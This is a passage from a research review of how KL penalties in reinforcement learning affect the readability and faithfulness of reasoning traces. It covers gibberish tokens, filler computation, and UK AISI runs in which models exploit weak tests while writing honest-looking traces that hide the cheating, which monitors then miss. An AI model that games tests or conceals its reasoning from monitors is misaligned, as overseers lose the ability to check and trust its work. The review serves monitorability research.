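Adly and colleagues don't report what share of responses was garbled or how long the episode lasted. They noticed the garbling partly because the curve for their penalty on repeated three-word sequences dipped sharply during the same period. This penalty is narrow, but it is closer to a measure of readability than anything in the on/off comparisons above.

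Later, the team does treat distance from the starting model as a possible problem. Gazal-R1 scored 71.9 per cent on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions that mostly test factual recall, down from 72.3 before reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop to the policy moving away from the concise style it had learned earlier, and add that a higher β might have preserved the score. A drop of 0.4 points is probably too small to need an explanation. But if the policy did lose its concise style, its traces would read differently, and the team could have measured that directly.

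### Olmo 3 and MAI-Thinking-1

The Allen Institute for AI used a strong KL penalty in one of its earlier models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a β of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter version, a hundred times the value in DeepSeek-R1. With that β, the penalty on the token in the first section's example would be about 0.52.

For the institute's later 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the KL divergence grew gradually during training, while response length increased and then levelled off. A team can track the divergence without penalising it, so this doesn't show whether there was a penalty or how strong it was. Scores from two general-quality graders also rose, but they would be evidence about readability only if the graders read the trace and judged its clarity, rather than the quality of the final response.

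Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* gives more detail about the traces. The model has about a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active per token. Microsoft AI started from a base model that had not been trained on reasoning traces and trained it without a KL term in the objective.

As the length limit rose during training, foreign words began to appear in the traces. Microsoft AI found that mixed-language traces coincided with spikes in the mismatch between the software that generated the responses and the software that trained on them, and that this eventually made training unstable. The team therefore had a practical reason to notice the loss of readability.

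Microsoft AI's main remedy was a reward of up to 0.5 for keeping the trace in English. Each non-English word reduces the reward by 0.0025, so it reaches zero after 200 such words and does not fall further. The other remedy was top-p sampling, which in this case draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 97 per cent of the probability. Microsoft AI found this about as effective against isolated foreign words.

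Top-p sampling has some of the effect that a KL penalty might have, but it acts earlier, when tokens are sampled. If a foreign word has a probability of 0.001 and more likely tokens already fill the 97 per cent, the policy never writes the word, so training can't reinforce it. A weak penalty lets the word appear and then slightly lowers its probability. The difference matters in this recipe because its clipping is loose, with an upper limit that varies between 2.5 and 5. A token that started at 0.001 and made the largest permitted gain each round could pass 0.5 between the fourth and seventh rounds, far sooner than under DAPO's limit.

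In this report, "collapse" means a sudden drop in benchmark scores, which differs from its meaning in the visual-spatial study. Microsoft AI traces these drops to small numerical differences between the generating and training software. To recover, the team fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on about a million successful traces from the run and resumed training from it. Like NVIDIA's resets, this would carry any drift in style into the next stage, because the new model learns to write as the old one did.

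The report prints excerpts from weaker and stronger checkpoints. In one, the stronger model tests four candidate values of a constant and excludes 512 because one of the two points that value would need is negative. The wording is terse, but a reader who knows the algebra can follow it. As with DAPO's examples, the team chose these excerpts to illustrate problem-solving, so they may not be typical.

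### Why length, entropy and accuracy are poor substitutes

In an earlier Gazal-R1 run, a penalty on long responses cut the average response from 1,428 tokens to 245, and the average later settled at 465. Adly and colleagues considered that a reasonable length for explaining a multiple-choice answer, but found that some responses were poorly written and seemed to contain hallucinations. In the translation runs, responses of similar length also differed in their reasoning, with early ones breaking the sentence into parts and later ones discussing its meaning.

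Entropy responds only weakly to stray words. If a policy inserts one particular stray word at random, once in every twenty tokens, average entropy rises by about 0.2 nats. The trace would be tiresome to read at best, but entropy varied by more than 0.2 nats late in the stable JustRL run.

Some recipes also regulate entropy directly, which makes it even less useful as a warning sign, because steady entropy then mostly shows that the control is working. When entropy falls below 0.2, UloRL stops training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with near certainty. Microsoft AI adjusts its clipping limit to keep entropy near 0.3.

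Accuracy can indicate readability only to the extent that the answer depends on the trace. The translation model did about equally well without a trace. In the visual-spatial study, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 when trained to answer directly, and 29.6 or 31.2 when trained to reason first. Adly and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right letter on a multiple-choice question through illogical reasoning. In all of these tasks, a trace could become unreadable without much effect on the score. This should be less likely on long mathematical problems, though even there the policy can drop verbs and explanations that it doesn't need.

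### What each recipe reported

The table covers recipes that trained without the penalty or compared runs with and without it, including those from earlier sections.

| Recipe | Starting model | β | Penalty ablated | Outcomes measured | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | 0 | No | Accuracy, length, entropy | Gibberish mentioned, not counted |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5 base models | 0 | No | Accuracy, length | No score for the trained models |
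| NVIDIA's ProRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0001, with resets | Yes | Entropy | Coherence claimed, not scored |
| Magistral | Mistral Medium 3 Instruct | 0 | No | Accuracy | Language mixing described, not counted |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0 and 0.01 | Yes, three times | COMETKiwi, length | Example traces only |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 0 and an unstated value | Yes | Accuracy, stability of scores | One example trace |
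| *Self-Aligned Reward* | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 and a penalty | Yes | Accuracy, length | Not part of the comparison |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | 0 and 0.0001 | Yes | Format reward | Not scored |
| Adly and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0 | No | Accuracy, length, repetition | Garbled episode described, not counted |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | No | Accuracy, entropy | Not reported |
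| Microsoft AI | MAI-Base-1 | No KL term | Not in its account of the recipe | Accuracy, entropy | Language mixing described, excerpts printed |

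## A direct sweep of the KL coefficient on small distilled models

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), Julian H, RohanS and colleagues set out to test how the KL penalty affects readability. They trained small reasoning models with different KL coefficients, sampling temperatures and length targets, and looked for traces that people couldn't read. The project was part of the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Its KL runs either penalised or rewarded divergence from the reference model, so they don't show what happens when a recipe drops the penalty. The published readability scores come from the temperature runs.

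### Design

The team started from two Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. NVIDIA also used the smaller one. The team trained both with GRPO in verl, typically with 128 questions per step and five responses to each. To save computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to the weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a matrix with 1,536 rows and columns, this means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

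Most of the training used GSM8K. Some runs used Big-Math, a larger collection that contains GSM8K along with harder material, including olympiad problems.

To score readability, the team had another language model, Grok 4 Fast, rate traces from 0 to 100. The instructions listed five criteria: English text, good grammar, ordinary word choice, ease of understanding, and a length neither too terse nor too wordy. Because one score covers all five, a drop from 90 to 70 could come from foreign words, broken sentences or padding. The team doesn't report checking the ratings against human readers.

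### Eight coefficients without a zero

Julian H and colleagues tested KL coefficients of −0.1, −0.05, −0.01, −0.001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A negative coefficient turns the penalty into a bonus for text that the reference model would be unlikely to write. They wanted to know whether a strong incentive to drift from the reference model would produce reasoning that was useful but unreadable.

The sweep does not include β = 0, and a run at that value would not behave like a midpoint between the positive and negative runs. At β = 0, a correct solution followed by a string of nonsense scores the same as the correct solution alone, whereas at negative β it scores higher. Nonsense in a negative-β run may therefore appear because the objective rewarded it, which would not be true in DAPO or Magistral, where β = 0.

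The runs with a negative KL coefficient are still useful as a stress test for removing the penalty. If a model's traces stay readable when training rewards divergence from the reference model, they should usually stay readable when training merely stops penalizing that divergence, at least over a run of the same length.

The runs at −0.001 and 0.001 are the closest to removing the KL penalty entirely. Two passes over GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions, at five responses each, make about 75,000 responses. In the crude model from the first section, the steady push from a coefficient of 0.001 would by then be about a quarter of the typical random variation, while the push from 0.05 would be about 14 times that variation. Readability scores from the −0.001 and 0.001 runs would have been a fair stand-in for scores from a run without the penalty, but the team did not publish any.

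*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared KL coefficients of 0 and 0.005 on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the penalty moderately reduced collapse. On a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty slowed the growth of the model's certainty and the loss of entropy. But the rewards in these runs were intrinsic, meaning they came from the model's own confidence rather than from a check of the answer. Such a reward can reinforce overconfidence, so the penalty was countering a problem that an outcome reward doesn't create in the same way.

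### Readable solutions with junk at the end

With negative coefficients, the models often still solved the problems, then filled the rest of the response with random or repeated tokens. In one transcript, asked how many hours a woman's after-work activities take, the model adds 1, 3, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, correctly gets 8, and closes its reasoning trace. It then restates its steps several times in increasingly terse sentences, each followed by another closing tag, before repeating an exclamation mark and a dollar sign for hundreds of tokens. In a second transcript, about a boy's marbles, the model works out the answer, 26, writes a tidy solution, and then repeats the boxed answer without stopping.

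In both cases the junk begins after the model has closed its trace, and the reasoning is intact. So the two published examples of negative KL going wrong don't show unreadable traces, although the full responses are unpleasant to read.

Two transcripts are too few to show how common this was. The team writes that it happened "frequently" and that the core reasoning survived "in many cases", but gives no percentages for any coefficient. They also don't say which coefficient or temperature was used for either transcript.

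The team also asked the model in the second transcript what the repeated phrase meant. The model went back over the marbles problem and restated the answer several times, which the team took as a sign that the repeated tokens are not part of a code the model can explain. This is weak evidence, because the phrase was the boxed answer and the model did write in its rambling response that the box was just formatting. A small model trained on mathematics might also fail to explain its output even if the output had a function.

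### Why the divergence went to the end

Julian H and colleagues suggest that the model diverges in the way that least risks its reward. Meaningless tokens raise the divergence, and placing them after the solution keeps them from interfering with the reasoning that earns the reward, as an odd word in the middle of a calculation might.

The form of the gradient supports this and suggests where the change begins. As the NVIDIA section showed, when the KL term is in the loss, training acts on KL(reference ‖ policy), and a negative β makes training increase it. This KL grows most when the policy stops doing something that the reference almost always does, such as ending the response once the answer is complete. If the reference ends there with probability 0.99, a policy that lowers that probability to 0.01 raises the KL at that position by about 4.5 nats without changing the solution.

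The KL bonus strongly rewards starting to write junk but rewards the long repeats that follow much less. Suppose the policy gives the first junk token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.00001. At β = −0.05, the KL term pushes that token up with a force of almost 0.05. After fifty copies, the reference also gives the next copy a high probability. If that probability is 0.95 and the policy's is 0.99, the force is only about 0.002. The loops may be mostly a side effect of a small model that has learned not to stop and has nothing left to write. NVIDIA's Run 3 had a similar problem with a positive penalty.

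Temperature made a large difference. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with negative coefficients such as −0.05 often stayed fully readable through two passes over GSM8K. In a transcript from the last step of one run, the model works out the price of some toys in plain sentences and gets the right total, 50 dollars. The team concludes that a negative coefficient pushes the model to diverge, and that temperature determines whether it can.

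This makes sense, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. At the start the policy matches the reference, so the KL term has zero gradient until something else moves the policy. In a choice between two tokens, one with a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1 comes up about once in a hundred samples at temperature 1.5. At 0.3 it comes up about once in ten billion, far less than once per run, so the first piece of junk never appears and the bonus has nothing to act on.

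The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the explanation for it. The team lists 0.9 to 1.5 as the range of temperatures in its experiments, so 0.3 looks like a separate trial, not part of a series, and the post doesn't compare runs at −0.05 across several temperatures. Low temperature also has drawbacks. In a test on the same starting model, *Scaling Up RL* found that training at 0.6 led to early instability and that higher temperatures helped prevent mode collapse late in training.

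### Accuracy and the word "determine"

The charts for the KL runs show accuracy on GSM8K and the share of traces that contain the word "determine". The word share is part of a test of controllability, which here means how far a model can choose what appears in its trace. The starting models use "determine" in most of their traces. The team compared how often a model wrote the word under the normal prompt and under one that told it not to. A model that can drop a word on request might also be able to leave out a suspicious step.

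Whatever its value for that purpose, the metric doesn't measure readability. A trace that opens with "I need to work out" is as clear as one that opens with "I need to determine". The worst gibberish the team printed, from a high-temperature run, is in a trace that begins "First, I need to determine".

The charts also compare runs that had the KL term only in the loss, as in standard GRPO, with runs that had it in both the loss and the reward. The runs with both were slightly more accurate and slightly less controllable.

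Putting the KL term only in the loss may have encouraged a different kind of drift from putting it in both the loss and the reward. Shah and colleagues tested the same low-variance estimate of the divergence and found that training was stable with it in the loss but collapsed with it only in the reward. They also show that using it in both places restores the correct gradient, up to a constant factor, when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would disturb this, but the runs with both terms probably came closer to the stated objective, KL(policy ‖ reference). With a negative β, that objective directly rewards text the reference would almost never write, while the loss-only version mainly rewards avoiding what the reference would write. One might therefore expect stranger vocabulary from the runs with both terms, but this can't be tested with only accuracy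 and the frequency of one word.

### Nonsense inside the trace at high temperature

The clearest examples of nonsense tokens came from the temperature experiments. On GSM8K, several runs at temperature 1.5 held or improved their accuracy while the models wrote more and more strange tokens. These runs also had an entropy bonus, equal to 0.005 times the entropy summed over the response. At one nat per token, a 300-token response would get a bonus of 1.5, which is more than the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. Without the bonus, or at temperature 1.3, the team saw little or no nonsense.

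In one transcript, from step 188 of 234, the model has to find how many weeks of babysitting will pay for a phone. Fragments of code, Korean, Thai, Arabic and Russian interrupt the sentences of the trace. Between them, the model subtracts 240 from 800, divides 560 by 80 and gets 7 weeks, all in ordinary English, so a reader can follow the argument by skipping the fragments.

Some tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across runs with different random seeds. Sampling noise alone would not produce the same few words each time, so something in the starting model or the training must have made them more likely.

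The judged readability curves come from a comparison on Big-Math. The team trained the smaller model on about 64,000 problems at temperature 1.5, this time with no entropy bonus, and trained a control at temperature 1. They sampled from both at temperature 1. The model trained at 1.5 eventually wrote some nonsense even at this lower temperature, which means training had changed the model itself and the strange tokens were no longer just an effect of noisy sampling. Most of the strange tokens replaced filler words, such as those that open a sentence.

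Unexpectedly, on problems that the models got wrong, the control's traces were less readable than those of the model trained at temperature 1.5. The team guesses that training at a high temperature first teaches the model to sharpen its probabilities, so that noise does less damage, and only later to tolerate nonsense. Until that later stage, the model's traces would look unusually tidy when sampled at temperature 1.

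Two other studies make the first half of this guess plausible. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and found that GRPO largely removed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's sensitivity to temperature. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that above temperature 1, a base model wrote more random and less coherent tokens, while the performance of a model trained with reinforcement learning stayed about the same. On one set of competition problems, the trained model needed a temperature of 0.9 to match the base model's entropy at 0.6. Neither study trained at a temperature of 1.5 or looked for nonsense that came back later.

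These runs provide little evidence about the KL penalty because the team didn't report β. If the team kept verl's usual GRPO settings, a weak penalty was active while the nonsense spread. That would fit the DAPO team's observation that gibberish tends to accompany high entropy.

### Length budgets

The third set of experiments rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for hitting a token budget, in an attempt to produce over-compressed traces. Each token above or below the budget usually reduced the reward by 0.002, so a right answer that missed the budget by 500 tokens received no reward.

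The model's answers became shorter, but not in the way the team had hoped. After 8,000 examples with budgets of either 10 or 500 tokens, it used about 270 tokens on problems with the smaller budget and got 86.5 per cent of them right, compared with 88.8 per cent with the larger budget. In a longer run with a fixed budget of 50 tokens, it mostly stopped calculating and instead adjusted its text to the right length. When asked by how many metres one runner beats another in a 200-metre race, it wrote five short sentences, three of which gave the answer as 14 instead of 56. A readability judge might well rate that trace highly because every sentence is plain English, but the trace contains no reasoning to check.

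When the team lowered the budget gradually, accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent, and the traces remained generally readable. They found no good example of compressed reasoning that was both hard to read and useful.

A commenter on the post got a different result with a length target when training Qwen3-4B to forecast events. The commenter penalised traces whose length fell outside a set window. Traces stayed normal with a window of 600 ± 400 tokens, became strange with a target of 1,000, and turned into complete gibberish with a target of about 1,600. The gibberish appeared sooner at higher temperatures. Only one example survives because the commenter had deleted the logs, but padding is a plausible cause. If a model has to produce extra text and its reward doesn't depend on what that text says, training gives it no incentive to keep the text sensible.

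### Conditions that favoured readable traces

The project was less likely to produce unreadable traces than a full-scale recipe would be. Both starting models had been trained on DeepSeek's cleaned traces, so they already had a strong tendency to write clear English. The problems were also easy. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* reports accuracy above 70 per cent on GSM8K for comparable 1.5-billion-parameter models. Most GSM8K questions need only a short calculation in plain words, so a model can't gain much there from a new way of reasoning.

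The training was also short. The GSM8K run in the babysitting example lasted 234 steps, about four passes over the questions, compared with 2,450 for the first version of ProRL and 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Low-rank updates restrict how the policy can change, although evidently not enough to prevent long runs of punctuation.

Most of these features would also have weakened any benefit from a positive penalty. If traces stay clear with or without the penalty, a sweep can't show that the penalty kept them clear.

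### Whether the nonsense tokens do any work

A model writes from left to right, so junk that follows the answer, as in the two negative-KL transcripts, can't have helped the model find it. In the high-temperature traces, the junk sits between the question and the answer, so it may have helped.

Julian H and colleagues think the models learned to ignore the strange tokens, since the calculation always appears in plain words between them. But visible reasoning doesn't prove that the models aren't also using the tokens around it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two very large models problems to answer without written reasoning, and inserted meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before the answer. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent. When the researchers copied the model's internal state at the dots from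 one problem into another, the answer often shifted towards that of the first problem, so the model was using those positions to calculate. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit.

It seems unlikely that the SPAR models were doing this. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Brauer and colleagues found that even a Qwen model with 480 billion gained only four points on one task and nothing on addition. Scrambled filler also helped less than dots or counting, and the SPAR junk was highly irregular. Some filler even lowers accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6 per cent of the time when given ten worked examples. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised this slightly, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut it to nearly zero. A much smaller model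 that kept its accuracy amid scraps of code and five alphabets probably had to learn to ignore them.

The SPAR team describes a better test but did not run it. The test involves fine-tuning one copy of the starting model on the unedited strange outputs and another on the same outputs with the gibberish deleted, then comparing their accuracy. Deleting gibberish from a half-finished trace and letting the trained model continue is less reliable, because the unfamiliar text alone might make the model do worse.

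Another commenter objected that the training may have been too short. If the trace already contains gibberish, a model that sometimes uses it should get slightly more reward than one that never does, so longer training would gradually teach the model to use it. On this view, studies in different settings might find gibberish the model doesn't use, gibberish whose content can be replaced, or gibberish the model depends on, all as stages of the same process. The team accepts that longer runs could have this effect.

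*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* gives some evidence against it, at least for small models. Its author trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model for up to 4,000 steps, or about a billion generated tokens, and rewarded it for correct answers and for traces that a language-model judge found illegible. With a weak judge, the model placed nonsense next to a normal solution, much as the negative-KL models did. With a stronger judge, which first picked out the lines that looked most like mathematics, the model wrote useless gibberish, and its accuracy never came close to that of readable reasoning.

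In that experiment, the model had to reason illegibly from the start, whereas the objection concerns a model that already solves problems in plain words but also produces junk text that it might start to use. One commenter on the experiment guessed that useful illegible reasoning would need a model 10 to 1,000 times larger. A more direct test of the objection would be to continue the temperature-1.5 run on Big-Math and check at intervals whether deleting the junk lowers accuracy.

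## The UK AI Security Institute's runs: the penalty and unfaithful reasoning

In June 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, a study of cheating. It is the closest thing to a clean comparison of reasoning traces with and without the KL penalty and, unlike the SPAR sweep, includes runs at β = 0. They measured faithfulness, meaning whether the trace matched what the model went on to do, but did not score readability. They found that traces more often failed to mention the cheating when the penalty was on.

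### Tasks too hard to solve honestly

The models had to write programs for competition problems that they could solve honestly less than 2 per cent of the time. The testing software had weaknesses, so a program could pass without solving the problem. The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each problem, described three such shortcuts and included a request not to use them.

The team had introduced this set-up in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A response earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. The content of the trace did not affect the reward.

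The team used DAPO's objective and added a GRPO-style KL penalty in some runs, with β = 0.02. This is 20 times the coefficient in DeepSeek-R1 and 200 times NVIDIA's. They trained Olmo-3-32B, an instruction-tuned model, with three random seeds and Qwen2.5-32B with one. They changed only the penalty between the runs with it and the runs without it.

Both models learned to cheat with or without the penalty. When the team varied β on Olmo-32B for the March report, lower values made the model learn to cheat sooner. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure when the reward came from a language model grader. KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 did not stop a Llama model from exploiting the grader.

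### What the traces left out

Olmo's traces were consistently less faithful with the KL penalty. The model typically worked towards an honest algorithm in its trace and then wrote a program that cheated, whereas without the penalty it learned to discuss the shortcut in its trace before using it. About 70 per cent of Qwen's traces were unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly 100 per cent were with it. UK AISI suspects that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions had given it a habit of writing honest-looking reasoning.

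The team noticed the pattern by chance while reading responses by hand, then trained more seeds to check it. If the penalty made no difference, all three penalised Olmo runs would be less faithful than all three unpenalised runs about one time in twenty. In the single pair of Qwen runs, the penalised run was also less faithful. The effect is therefore probably real in this setting, but its size is uncertain.

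### The penalty as a hidden reward on the trace

UK AISI argues that the penalty acts as a reward on the trace, even though the developers reward only the outcome. For a fixed policy, penalising KL(policy ‖ reference) has the same expected value as giving every token an extra reward of

$$r_t=-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}$$

where y_t is the token that the policy wrote. Tokens in the trace receive this reward along with tokens in the program.

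Honest attempts almost never pass the tests, so cheating responses get nearly all the positive advantages and training makes cheating programs more common. The prompt describes the shortcuts, so the model can write one without working anything out first. A response that announces the shortcut gets the same 5 points as one that cheats after an honest-looking trace, so on average the task reward favours neither kind of trace.

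That leaves the penalty as the only consistent influence on what the trace discusses. The reference model usually responds to a programming problem by trying to solve it, so a sentence about cheating incurs a larger penalty than a sentence that works on the problem honestly. Over many updates, the policy stops writing sentences about cheating but keeps writing the programs that earn the reward.

At β = 0.02, the KL penalty on the token in the first section's example was about 0.1. A penalty of that size on the first word of a plan to cheat is far too small to outweigh the 4 points for passing the tests, but it can determine which of two passing responses scores higher.

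In the crude model from the first section, a β of 0.001 needs about 400 times as many pushes as a β of 0.02 to match random variation. Removing a penalty as weak as DeepSeek's may therefore improve faithfulness much less than removing AISI's did.

The argument applies only when the model can cheat without reasoning about it in the trace. If the model has to work out the shortcut step by step, the task reward favours traces that contain those steps, and UK AISI expects this effect to outweigh the penalty. To see how often models need such reasoning, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find known weaknesses in several test environments without writing any reasoning, and the models almost always succeeded.

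The KL term made up only about 2 to 3 per cent of the total loss, but the team cites earlier research in which 1 per cent was enough to constrain what a model explored. The term's share of the loss is also a poor guide to its effect, because the penalty matters most on tokens where the other gradients cancel out.

The team also measured KL divergence separately for the reasoning trace and the program. Divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful traces than in one that also rewarded faithfulness. This fits the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence for it, because a trace that looks like an honest attempt will have low divergence from the reference model whatever caused the model to write it.

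UK AISI concludes that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning should disclose any KL penalty. It lists entropy terms and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's probabilities for text the model itself wrote, among other possible hidden rewards.

### Where the penalty enters the calculation

The first section's formula for the best penalised policy seems at first to predict the opposite result, because that policy keeps the reference model's relative odds among responses with equal rewards. If the reference model rarely cheats but usually says so when it does, the best penalised policy should usually say so too.

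Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses has a trace with an explicit plan to use a shortcut, and half of those responses then use it. Suppose also that only one response in a million uses the shortcut after an honest-looking trace. A policy that always writes out the plan and uses the shortcut diverges from the reference model by ln 2,000, or about 7.6 nats. A policy that always uses the shortcut after an honest-looking trace diverges by ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, so the KL penalty over the whole response is smaller for open cheating.

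GRPO's gradient does not make this comparison, because when the KL term is in the loss, the penalty's push on each token depends only on that token's probabilities. Training makes the announcement less likely because it is unusual, and gives it no credit for making the cheating program that follows less surprising. A penalty subtracted from the reward for the whole response, as in some forms of PPO, would include that credit.

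Some of the unfaithfulness may therefore come from how GRPO applies the penalty rather than from the penalty itself. A run with the same β but the KL term in the reward would test this.

### Penalising only the output

As a possible remedy, UK AISI applied the penalty only to the tokens after the trace. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces, to about 50 per cent.

The improvement supports the proposed mechanism, because it came from removing the direct pull on the reasoning tokens. But the traces were still less faithful than in the runs with no penalty, which suggests that this pull isn't the whole explanation. Some of the remaining effect may be indirect, since the same weights produce the trace and the program. The remaining effect may also be due to chance, as the team doesn't report repeating this run with other seeds.

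A second remedy worked better. The team kept the penalty on the whole response and deducted 0.5 points when a language-model judge found the trace unfaithful. The traces then became almost entirely faithful. When every response in a group passes the tests, GRPO's rescaling can turn this deduction into a full-sized advantage, as it can with the small language rewards.

However, the judge that set the deduction also measured the result, so the model may partly have learned what satisfies that judge. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose an objective that doesn't require labels in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. It raises the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. In tests on three models with degraded traces, it restored most or all of the lost monitorability (how well a monitor can use a trace to detect misbehaviour).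 A trace in a private code could in principle also have high mutual information with the output, so the objective doesn't by itself guarantee that people can read the trace.

Models whose reasoning traces described their cheating showed misaligned behaviour on AISI's other tests about three times as often as models that cheated without mentioning it. The team suggests that reasoning about the cheating makes the model absorb it more deeply. The March report raises another possibility, that misalignment is harder to detect in a model whose traces don't describe its goals.

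### What the runs show about readability

The June study assumes that a KL penalty helps keep text readable. The team gives this as a reason companies might use one, and warns that a model trained without it could drift into text people can't follow, but tests neither claim. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues raise a similar worry about outcome rewards in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), arguing that training on outcomes at larger scale may no longer encourage legible reasoning.

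The March report came closer to measuring the effect. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo-7B at β = 0 and β = 0.02, then ran one monitor for faithfulness and another for gibberish in the model's output. They plotted both results but gave no numbers in the text. They describe the β = 0.02 run as "better", although its traces were substantially less faithful, so they may mean that it produced less gibberish.

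If so, this pair of runs is direct but weak evidence that the penalty reduces gibberish while making traces less faithful. The evidence is weak because there is only one run at each setting and the report doesn't give separate gibberish rates for the trace and the program. Olmo-7B's behaviour also varied between experiments. The team told a reader that the model had not learned to cheat at β = 0 in the main sweep, whereas the two runs with the gibberish monitor had similar rates of cheating.

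Some of the models the team tested wrote garbled reasoning. According to the March report, the team replaced an earlier judge partly because it had misclassified garbled text as strategic planning. The report doesn't link the garbling to β.

The missing comparison wouldn't require new training, because UK AISI released the checkpoints and sampled responses from the June runs, including the traces. Anyone could have human graders score traces from both sets of runs for readability.

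### Memorisation and other explanations

The same three shortcuts worked on every problem, so a model could memorise one and write it regardless of its trace. UK AISI doubts that memorisation alone explains the result, because Olmo could also have memorised them in the runs without the penalty, where its traces were faithful.

Memorisation may still be necessary for the effect. A reader of the March report took responses from one of the released checkpoints, deleted the whole trace, and let the model continue. All 20 samples still cheated. The model evidently didn't need its trace to cheat, and the penalty should have the most influence in that case. If each problem had required a different shortcut, the model might have relied more on its trace, and the penalty might have had less influence.

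Another set of runs in the March report suggests that Olmo's traces can become unfaithful without a penalty. The team trained models on synthetic documents about the shortcuts and then, because of a configuration mistake, also described the shortcuts in the prompt. Olmo-32B cheated without mentioning it in its traces. These runs probably had no penalty, because the team had fixed β at 0 for training after the synthetic documents. However, the evidence comes from a keyword search, which can miss indirect descriptions of cheating.

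The difficulty of the problems may also have lowered faithfulness in all the runs. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On a monitorability scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Difficulty can't explain the difference between AISI's runs with and without the penalty, since both used the same problems, but it is a reason not to expect the same rates on easier tasks.

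Xiong and colleagues also found that checkpoints with lower entropy tended to be more monitorable. A KL penalty helps keep entropy up, so this might be another way it makes traces less informative. That is speculative, because the finding is a correlation and the study did not vary the penalty.

The measurement depends on a language-model judge, and the team reports no comparison with human labels. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a trace considers and rejects a shortcut but the program that follows uses it. The team also had to revise its interpretation of the results for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss reasoning models. These models had learned to write two traces in a row and described the cheating in only one, so the result depended on which text counted as the trace.

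### Unfaithful traces without a penalty

No one appears to have published a replication of the on/off comparison since June 2026. The most relevant later work is *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), which uses a training objective with no KL term. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on three tasks, with three seeds each, and rewarded behaviour that contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and they rewarded responses that exceeded it.

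The models learned to exceed the word limit, sometimes writing three times as many words as allowed, while their traces mainly discussed how to stay within it. Across all three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating responses. Traces can therefore be unfaithful without a KL penalty, although the penalty may make unfaithful traces more common.

| | UK AISI | Yan and Hewitt |
|---|---|---|
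| KL coefficient β | 0 and 0.02 | No KL term |
| Models | Olmo-3-32B, Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Prompt describes how to cheat | Yes | No |
| Measure | Judge compares trace with output | Monitor predicts cheating from trace |
| Result without a penalty | Faithful for Olmo, about 70% unfaithful for Qwen | 82% of cheating responses missed |

The prompts may explain much of the difference between these results and Olmo's. Yan and Hewitt observe that models mostly reason about what the prompt contains. AISI's prompt described the shortcuts, so a trace would naturally discuss them, while Yan and Hewitt's prompts described only the task.

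Their remedy supports this explanation. They had a language model infer what the faulty reward favoured, added its description to the prompt for half of the sampled responses, and trained the model to write the same responses without the description. The share of cheating responses that the monitor flagged rose from 18 to 85 per cent. Olmo's openness at β = 0 may therefore have depended on AISI's prompt. Removing the penalty could improve faithfulness less in an ordinary recipe, where the prompt doesn't mention any weakness in the tests.

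The same study reports that in some coding runs without a penalty, the gpt-oss traces shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". These are easy to read but don't show how the model reached its program. As with the earlier recipes, there is no matching run with a penalty, so we can't tell whether a penalty would have kept the traces longer.

### A possible trade-off

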